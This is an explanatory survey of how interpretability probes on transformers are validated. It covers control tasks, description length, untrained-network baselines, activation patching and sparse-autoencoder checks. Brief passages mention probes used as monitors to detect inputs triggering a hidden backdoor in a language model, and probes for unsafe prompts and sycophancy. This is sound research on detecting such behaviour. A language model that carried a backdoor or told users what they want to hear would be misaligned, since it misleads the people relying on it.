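# How probes of transformers are validated, and how far their results can be trusted

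## What is a probe, and what can its result show?

A probe is a measurement of a neural network's internal state, meant to reveal what the model represents or computes. Most probes are small classifiers. Researchers run a trained model on many inputs, record the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and train a separate classifier to predict some property of the input from those numbers. If the classifier can tell from the numbers recorded at the word "keys" that the noun is plural, then those numbers carry information about plurality. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, and much of the literature on probing debates how to find out whether it does.

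Probing is one method of interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computation that produces the behaviour. A probe is mechanistic when someone offers its result as evidence about the steps of that computation, not only about what information is present. Most of this work now concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

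### One sentence through a transformer

The prompt "The keys to the cabinet" can continue with "are" but not "is", because an English verb agrees with its subject, which here is "keys". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, so agreeing with it would give the wrong verb. To get the verb right, a model has to carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position where it predicts the next word.

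The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. This is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The vector at each position has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

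Each layer adds to the stream twice. Writing h for the stream as it enters the layer, and leaving out a rescaling step that most analyses also leave out, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and carry information from one token position to another. At the position of "cabinet", a head assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one. The weights sum to one and depend on how well a "query" vector computed at "cabinet" matches a "key" vector computed at each of these positions. The head then takes the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds a linear transformation of the result to the stream at "cabinet". A head that puts most of its weight on "keys" can therefore copy that noun's grammatical number to the position of "cabinet". The feed-forward part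 (also called an MLP) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The units between the two matrices are the neurons.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the subject is plural and the logit of "are" is higher than that of "is", the model has got the agreement right. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally for one input, at a given layer and token position.

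### The linear probe

The commonest probe is a logistic regression on the activation at one layer and one position. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, write the probe for number as

p(singular | r) = σ(θ · r + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the activation, θ is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. In BERT, the model they studied, r has 768 entries, so the probe has 769 parameters. BERT is an older transformer that fills in a masked word from the text on both sides.

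Suppose activations had only two entries, and training gave θ = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. If the activation at "key" is (1, 0.5), the sum is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the probability that the noun is singular is σ(2), or about 0.88. If the activation at "keys" is (−1, 0.5), the sum is −2 and the probability drops to about 0.12. Training adjusts θ and b until the probabilities fit a set of labelled nouns, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then scores the probe on new sentences, preferably with new nouns, since otherwise it may only have memorised a word list. The probe also gives later experiments a specific direction to remove or reverse, because its output changes when an activation moves along θ but not when it moves at right angles to θ.

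The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a well-known image model, the error of their probes fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one, so Alain and Bengio explained the drop by arguing that a linear probe measures how easy information is to read, not how much there is. In their example, a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw code contain the same information, but a person could recognize the lion in time only from the photograph. They also found that layers with random, untrained weights could make information easier for a probe to read. In a small digit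 classifier, such layers cut the error from 8% to 2%.

In language research, probing began slightly before it had that name. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups tested sentence vectors and the internal states of translation systems for properties such as sentence length, tense and parts of speech. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning showed that distances in a sentence's parse tree are linearly decodable from a transformer. These early researchers mainly wanted to find out what the vectors contained. Belinkov observes that they largely assumed the model uses what a probe finds.

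### Other ways of looking inside

Some probes need no training. For instance, a researcher can read a head's attention weights directly and check whether the position that predicts the verb puts its weight on the subject. Such a probe cannot memorise anything because it has no fitted parameters, but a large attention weight does not prove that the head affects the output.

Other methods change the computation and watch what happens. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, and measures the change in output. If ablating a head makes the model waver between "is" and "are", the head was doing something the prediction depended on. Activation patching replaces an internal state with its value from a run on another input. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, break the procedure into three runs: a clean run on "The keys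 to the cabinet", with all activations saved; a corrupted run on "The key to the cabinet"; and a repeat of one of them with a single component's activation taken from the other. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, score the result as

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

where Δ is the logit of the right verb form for the clean prompt minus the logit of its rival. If Δ is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching one head, that head has restored half of the contrast.

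A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a given behaviour. The usual test is faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit is left intact. A circuit for subject-verb agreement might consist of a few attention heads that move information about the subject's number and some neurons that act on it.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, such as "plural subject". Unlike a linear probe, an SAE is trained without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means.

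### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose a probe for number scores 98%. People have drawn at least four different conclusions from results of this kind:

1. The property is decodable: a probe can predict the subject's number from activations better than a stated baseline.
2. The model uses it: the activations that carry number affect which verb the model predicts.
3. It is a step in a stated algorithm: particular components write the subject's number into the residual stream, and others read it there and raise the logit of "are" or "is".
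4. The same algorithm operates in other models.

Showing that a property can be decoded from a model's representations requires the probe's score on held-out data and a baseline to compare it with. An accuracy of 87.8, Belinkov's example, might be far above what a probe gets from an untrained network or on a control task with randomly assigned labels, or it might be no better. Lasri and colleagues found that a linear probe on BERT removes nearly all uncertainty about the grammatical number of nouns and verbs at every layer. Their later interventions showed that BERT relies on separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs, even though a single probe trained on both had done just as well, which would suggest a shared encoding. So even a nearly perfect probe can give the wrong picture of how a model organises the information it encodes.

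Decodability is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that identified the inputs triggering a hidden backdoor in a language model almost without error. Such a monitor can work without anyone knowing what the model does with the signal.

To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, one has to intervene on the model's activations. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, trained a series of linear probes on BERT to find eight directions that encode number. They then pushed the activations along those directions to the opposite side, so that later layers should process a singular subject as plural. On sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire [is/are] happy", BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time before the change and the wrong one 84.6%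 of the time after it. This reversal is convincing because general damage to the network would tend to push accuracy towards 50%, whereas here BERT still conjugated verbs, but for the wrong number. Applying the same push to words other than nouns and verbs did not harm BERT's predictions for those words, while intervening along eight random directions made those predictions far worse. However, the 84.6% figure comes from the strongest setting they tried, which moves an activation to four times its original distance on the opposite side. Gentler settings gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

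Decodable properties do not always pass this test. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets correctly. A probe could decode the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the probe's directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder tasks. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. The models may still use depth, since further interventions indicated that the residual directions help to compute where the attention head attends.

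A claim about an algorithm has to specify what each component does, with evidence for each part. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) make such a claim about subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, an open model from Google. By patching heads one at a time, they found that head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect on the choice of verb. Its output at the last position varies mainly along one direction, with singular subjects on one side and plural on the other. A single neuron in the same layer's feed-forward part takes a positive value for plurals, promoting "are" and "were", and a negative value for singulars, promoting "is" and "has". Adding the direction found in English sentences to the head's output on Spanish ones flipped singular verbs to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. The account is well supported from the head to the verb,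 but how the subject's number reaches the head remains partly open, because the head spreads its attention broadly over the sentence instead of focusing on the subject, and the words in between pick up the subject's number in middle layers.

A different diagram might also have passed. Makou and colleagues ran an automatic circuit search on five models, changing only how common the words in the prompts were. For both subject–verb agreement and a copying task, the search returned circuits with different connections. These circuits seemed to do the same job, because connections found with rare words also helped on common words, and vice versa. Two different circuits are therefore weak evidence of two algorithms, and finding one circuit does not establish which algorithm the model runs.

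To show that a finding is general, researchers have to repeat the whole analysis in other models, and weaker evidence is easily mistaken for this. Hao and Linzen repeated their intervention on 25 further BERTs trained from different random starting weights, with similar results. This shows that all of them use a linear encoding of number, but it is little evidence about the steps. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found heads with a similar role in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, and tested no other family. Gidi and colleagues covered 29 languages and five model families, and found that languages whose verbs change with the subject tend to rely on the same heads within a model. They did not compare heads between models, because head 7 of layer 13 in one model does not correspond to head 7 of layer 13 in another. Components have to be matched by what they do. The best-known candidate for such a match across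 small and large models is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it.

### Why there is no answer key

In most sciences of measurement, researchers can calibrate an instrument against a known quantity. They can't calibrate a probe this way on a language model pretrained on web text, because nobody knows the model's mechanisms in advance. Developers design the training process but don't specify the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Human intuition about those mechanisms is a poor substitute. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a Fourier transform, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect. Someone who expected the model to carry digits might have trained a flexible enough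 probe to find carrying, even though the model used a different method.

A sensible-looking explanation is also weak evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper urging the field to study how training shapes models, notes that sparse autoencoders give plausible readings even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It proposes that a real mechanism should predict behaviour on inputs unlike those that suggested it, especially those where an easier shortcut would fail. For subject-verb agreement, these are sentences like the one about the keys and the cabinet, where the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject.

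Researchers check probe results in three ways. Controls, such as random labels and untrained networks, estimate how high a probe would score if there were nothing to find. Interventions test whether the output depends on what the probe reads, though they may also push a network into states it would never enter on its own. The third way is to study systems where researchers know the answer in advance, either because they built the mechanism in or because the task leaves little doubt about what a model must track. Bracket sequences are such a task, since depth and the matching opener follow from the string by simple rules, and researchers can check a probe's reading against them. The drawback is that these models tend to be small. Those of Sharma and colleagues have two layers with one attention head each, and they did not test whether larger models show the same gap between what a probe can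 decode and what affects the output.

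## How much of a probe's score would appear without a learned mechanism?

Suppose a probe identifies each word's part of speech with 97% accuracy. Some of that score may have nothing to do with what the model learned. With enough parameters and labelled examples, a probe can learn the task from any activations that distinguish one word from another. Even a network with random weights passes on information about its input words. Control tasks estimate how much a probe can learn by itself, and probing an untrained network shows how high the score can be before the network has learned anything.

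### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. ELMo starts from a fixed vector for each word and passes it through two layers of a recurrent network (an LSTM), which carry information along the sentence. They trained the probes on about 40,000 correctly tagged sentences to give each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

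The control task keeps the sentences and the 45 tags but makes the answers arbitrary:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random. Common tags come up more often, so that their frequencies resemble the real ones.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "cabinet" draws the past-tense verb tag, it keeps it everywhere.
3. Train a new probe of the same design, on the same activations, to predict these tags.
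4. Score it on held-out sentences and compare:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that were not in its training sentences, so the highest possible score is below 100%.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one does almost as well on tags that have no connection with English. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its control accuracy to 80.6% and its real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve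 selectivity. On a second task, finding each word's parent in the parse tree, the control rule attached each word to itself, to the first word or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real parse trees and 93.0% on the control task.

Selectivity also changes how the layers compare. Earlier studies found that part-of-speech probes do slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, which suggests that the first represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang ran both probes on both layers and on an untrained LSTM fed ELMo's trained word vectors. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

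| Activations | Linear probe: real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Hidden-layer probe: real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The hidden-layer probe predicts parts of speech no better from ELMo's second layer than from a network that has learned nothing from context. But the second layer is harder to memorise from, so Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe's accuracy there must come from something other than word identity. The first layer's small lead over the second may only mean that words are easier to recognise closer to the input. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

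A control accuracy of 71.2% shows that the probe can memorise, but it doesn't show that memorisation accounts for 71 points of the accuracy on the real task. If a simple rule predicts the real labels from the activations, training may find that rule before the probe memorises them. Selectivity can therefore indicate that memorisation could have contributed to the score, but it doesn't separate the model's contribution from the probe's.

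### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the premise that a probe should be simple. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing an activation R reduces uncertainty about a tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the tags, in bits, and H(T | R) is the entropy that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss on unlimited new data is never lower than it. The best-performing probe therefore gives the closest estimate, however complex it is, and there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a probe that finds what the activations encode.

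Pimentel and colleagues' next argument is more damaging to probing as a whole, because it implies that a perfect probe would reveal facts about English and nothing about BERT. As with Alain and Bengio's image classifiers, processing cannot add information, so the activations contain no more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. They also contain no less, provided that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, since one could then in principle recover the sentence from them. The same reasoning applies to a network with random weights if it also gives every sentence different activations. Training can still change how easily a probe extracts the information, and Pimentel and colleagues urged the field to define this "ease of extraction" but did not offer a definition themselves.

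Pimentel and colleagues compared probes on BERT's activations with probes on fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore the sentence, and called the difference in remaining uncertainty the gain. In English, the part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText leaves 0.39 bits and a probe on BERT leaves 0.23, so the gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish the gain was −0.13 bits, which the theory forbids, because BERT's activations determine the word and so must be at least as informative as the word alone. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a good enough probe on limited data. If so, the measured gain depends on how easily a probe can extract the information, and the argument that a probe's complexity doesn't matter holds only for probes that nobody can build. On a task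 that needs more context, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in all eleven languages, by at most 12%.

They also find control tasks artificial. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task gives it the same tag every time. The ideal solution is then a lookup table with no learned parameters. Choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. A related limit is that this kind of control task can detect only the memorisation of words. If a probe learns its own rule from traces of the neighbouring words, random tags for single words won't reveal it.

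A further objection came from an experiment. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, worked with GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, and replaced the separate classifier with a prompt. They fed the model a sentence followed by the word in question, and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors so that the model's own next-token prediction would be the right tag. They compared this with two ordinary probes, on the trained model and on a GPT-2 with random weights. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

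| Probe | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Trained: random tags | Random GPT-2: real tags | Random: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on trained GPT-2, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But it does best on the untrained-network test, because its accuracy on random GPT-2 is barely above the 12.6% that comes from always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues traced the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. If that were true, control scores wouldn't depend on which network the activations come from, but all three fell sharply on the random one. Control accuracy therefore also measures how well a network's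 activations let a probe tell words apart. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, by contrast, the untrained network made random tags easier to learn. That network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset GPT-2's parameters, which may explain the difference.

### Description length

One way to measure ease of extraction is to count how much a probe has to learn before it does well. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat this as a communication problem. Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, she can send that label in −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get one to him.

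In what they call the online code, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the probe's design, random seed and training procedure. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until block S − 1 of this second kind completes the dataset. The total is

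L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), for i = 1 to S − 1

where θᵢ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first tᵢ labels.

For example, take 800 nouns with the labels singular and plural, so that K = 2, and compare activations from two layers, A and B. The blocks end at 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels. Suppose that probes trained on all 800 labels score 97% on new nouns for either layer, but that they improve at different speeds along the way:

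| Labels sent | Layer A: bits per label | Layer A: bits | Layer B: bits per label | Layer B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.25 | 25 | 1 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 401–800 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Total | | 185 | | 400 |

A code length of 0.25 bits for a label means the probe gave the correct label a probability of about 0.84, and 0.1 bits means about 0.93. After 100 labels, the probe on layer A is already useful, while the probe on layer B is still at chance. Both probes reach the same final accuracy, but the code for layer B is more than twice as long.

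Code length separates real tags from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, while the online code was 96 kilobits long for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the random tags never had the shorter code. They also tried a second code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that don't save more bits than they add. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the probe kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags on ELMo's first layer, and 272 and 260 for the random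 ones.

Code length still depends on the probe's design and training procedure, so it measures how easily a particular kind of probe can extract a property. It also needs a baseline. Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's layers above the word vectors with random matrices and measured again. For parts of speech, the online code was 462 kilobits long with the word vectors alone, 294 with the random layers and 192 with ELMo's trained first layer. The random layers thus gave more than 60% of the reduction that the trained layer gave, presumably because they too mix in information about neighbouring words. For labelling phrases, such as noun phrases and verb phrases, the figures were 1,149, 1,081 and 570 kilobits, so the random layers gave only about 12% of the reduction. How much appears without learning therefore depends heavily on the property. The two codes disagreed in one case, coreference (deciding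 whether two expressions refer to the same thing). The online code was shorter for ELMo's trained second layer, but the code that includes the probe's weights was slightly shorter for the random one.

### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers deliberately did not correct for testing a very large number of spots at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a BERT with random weights. The experimenters gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Some of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), and a simple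 probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss because it is based on real information in the activations. A random network still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, so an average over the sentence reflects which words were in it, and a probe can learn which words go with good reviews. It would be a mistake to attribute this information to BERT's training.

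The paper proposes to test the probe against many random networks instead of against chance. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on B networks with the same architecture and random weights, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If four of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p = 5/101, or about 0.05. If none does, p is about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough for p to fall below 0.05, provided none of them matches or beats the trained one.

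Sentiment probes on 1,000 film-review sentences beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. BERT may still represent sentiment, because averaging over a whole sentence probably favours simple word counts, and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information, since much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing trained and random networks measures what training added to that information.

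A third experiment used Pythia-160M, a small language model. Earlier work had found that linear probes can read the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations, and had taken this as a sign of an internal map. The random networks in this experiment kept the trained word vectors. A probe on those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. This fell to about 38% by the last random layer, while trained layers raised it slightly above 45%. The final gap was about 25 standard deviations, so training the layers clearly contributed, but most of the "map" was already in the word vectors.

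What the comparison measures depends on which random network is used. Resetting all the weights tests whether training contributed anything. Resetting everything except the word vectors measures what training the layers above them adds, and using a partly trained model measures what the rest of training added. Another option the paper lists is to rotate a layer's activations at random. This can't test whether a property is linearly decodable, because a linear probe can score just as well with its weights rotated to match. It could test a claim about a single neuron, because the rotation mixes that neuron's activation with those of others. Some methods build the comparison into their result. MechanisticProbe, for example, corrects its score for what a random model achieves.

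### Four failure modes

Random networks catch some errors and miss others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

1. Estimation error. The result changes with the random seed, the data or the settings, or it comes from many tests without a correction. In Voita and Titov's experiments, ELMo's first layer beat its second on part-of-speech accuracy with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lost with another (97.38% against 97.48%).
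2. Misspecification. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A linear probe would fail in this way if a model encoded grammatical number along a curve.
3. Non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Suppose a network copies a yes-or-no input to two units, A and B, and answers yes if either is on. A circuit with only A reproduces every answer, and so does a circuit with only B.
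4. Mismatch between measurement and claim. A researcher shows that a property is decodable and reports that the network computes it.

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and comparison with random networks removes much of the mismatch. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems. In the two-unit example, if an experimenter switched A on while the input was "no", the network would answer "yes", and the circuit with only B would fail to predict it. But in a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, and some causal methods produce explanations even for random networks.

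### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The features of a sparse autoencoder still have to be interpreted, even though it needs no labels and so might seem to avoid the problem of a probe that learns the task. There are too many features to read by hand, so researchers usually have another language model interpret them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scores for such interpretations can be used to tell a trained transformer from a random one.

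They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had entries, and could use 32 of them at a time. There were five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with all its weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
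- a model with redrawn weights that kept its trained token embeddings
- a negative control, in which the trained model received fresh noise in place of each token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

For 100 features from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B read passages in which the feature was active and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were the ones that had activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the negative control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of both versions broadly equally well. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that explanation scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

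The features themselves differed between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated each feature most strongly and measured how widely its activity spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones, because many of their features responded to a single token. For instance, one feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, running shoes or medical simulators. Such a feature is easy to explain accurately. Only the trained model also had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations well.

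A random network may have interpretable features because language already consists of sparse features and random layers preserve them. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of feature values, nearly all zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find z. A random network may also create some of the sparsity. When Heap and colleagues fed noise with no sparse structure to a small random network, its outputs were nearly as easy to describe with a few features as those from sparse inputs. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

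Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find nothing new in trained models, and they tested one model family on one collection of text. Karvonen and colleagues had found that SAEs recover far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts tend to be rare and tied to particular words, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be.

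*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises part of the SAE instead of the model. It compares fully trained SAEs with ones whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder holds the features' directions. In a test that predicts labelled concepts from five features at a time, the frozen versions scored only 3–8% lower. When the decoder's directions could move only slightly from their random starting points, the SAE preserved the model's predictions about as well as a standard one. A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses, even when the model is fully trained.

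### Random transformers that solve tasks

So far, a random network has served as an example of a system with no mechanism to find. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, complicate this picture. They took transformers with two layers, froze all the attention and feed-forward weights at their random starting values, and trained only the vectors for tokens and positions at the input and the matrix that produces the logits at the output. With activations of 1,024 entries, these models reached 100% accuracy on four tasks:

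- addition modulo 199
- addition of two ten-digit numbers
- deciding whether a string of parentheses balances
- finding an earlier occurrence of a marker in a list and returning the value that followed it

Induction heads can solve the last of these tasks, and the frozen models solved it with similar attention patterns. A head in the first layer attended from each value to its marker, and a head in the second attended from the final marker to the right value. For modular addition, the trained embeddings formed a circle, as they do in fully trained models. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random layers already contained usable algorithms, and that training the embeddings moved the activations into a small subspace where those algorithms operate.

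The frozen models needed wide activations to do well. With only 16 entries, they scored 1.3% on modular addition and 7.5% on the marker task, while a fully trained model of that size scored 97.2% on modular addition but only 12.0% on the marker task. Training only the output matrix of a wide model also failed, with a score of 0.4% on new modular sums. This variant is the closest to an ordinary linear probe on a random network, because it trains only a readout of the activations.

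Frozen transformers also perform much worse than fully trained ones on some tasks. A frozen transformer memorised 4.5% of a random table of number pairs, while a fully trained one memorised 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a frozen model with activations of 512 entries predicted text about as well as a fully trained model with activations of 32. The frozen model's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

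Training fitted these models' embeddings to the particular random layers above them, so they aren't strictly untrained baselines. In the baselines with trained word vectors described earlier, the vectors were trained with other layers and never adapted to the random ones. A random transformer can carry out a real algorithm once its inputs and outputs are trained, so a method that finds an induction-like pattern in one of Zhong and Andreas's models hasn't made a false discovery, even though gradient descent never changed the attention heads.

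## Does a probe read the property it is named after?

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for grammatical number on plural sentences from news reports and singular ones from children's books. A probe that only tells the two genres apart will score as well as one that finds number. The difference in genre is a confound. Comparing the probe with one trained on random labels doesn't reveal it, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to genre as well as to number. A comparison with untrained networks may also miss it, since training probably improves how a model represents both genre and grammar.

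Many studies of the problem report AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

### What the text alone gives away

The simplest check is to train a classifier on the text alone, without using the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studies probes for unsafe prompts, describes the usual method. Each prompt is converted to a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number is the word's count in the prompt, weighted up if the word is rare and down if most prompts contain it. A logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, then predicts the label from these weighted counts instead of from activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026)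 accepts a probe as evidence about a model's internal information only if the probe beats both such a classifier and a constant guess of the most common label.

A probe's apparent gain can depend heavily on the baseline. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe picked the right emotion out of ten for 63.6% of texts. That is 53 points better than the same probe trained on shuffled labels (10.6%), but only nine points better than word counts alone (54.6%). For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that word counts came within 0.01–0.03 AUROC of the probe on a Gemma model and within 0.03–0.08 on a Llama model. The gap was wider for sentiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), where the probe scored 0.97 and word counts scored 0.83, probably because word counts handle phrases such as "not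 bad" poorly.

The baseline should be given all the text the model has processed. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes predicting a model's decision beat a text classifier only modestly before the model writes out its reasoning, and substantially afterwards. It concludes that information about the decision appears during the reasoning. But the classifier received only the prompt, and the written reasoning may state the decision.

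If the probe only ties with the text classifier, its score is no evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary. The tie doesn't prove that the probe relies on vocabulary, though, because two methods can succeed on easy data for different reasons.

### Kinds of reasoning or kinds of test

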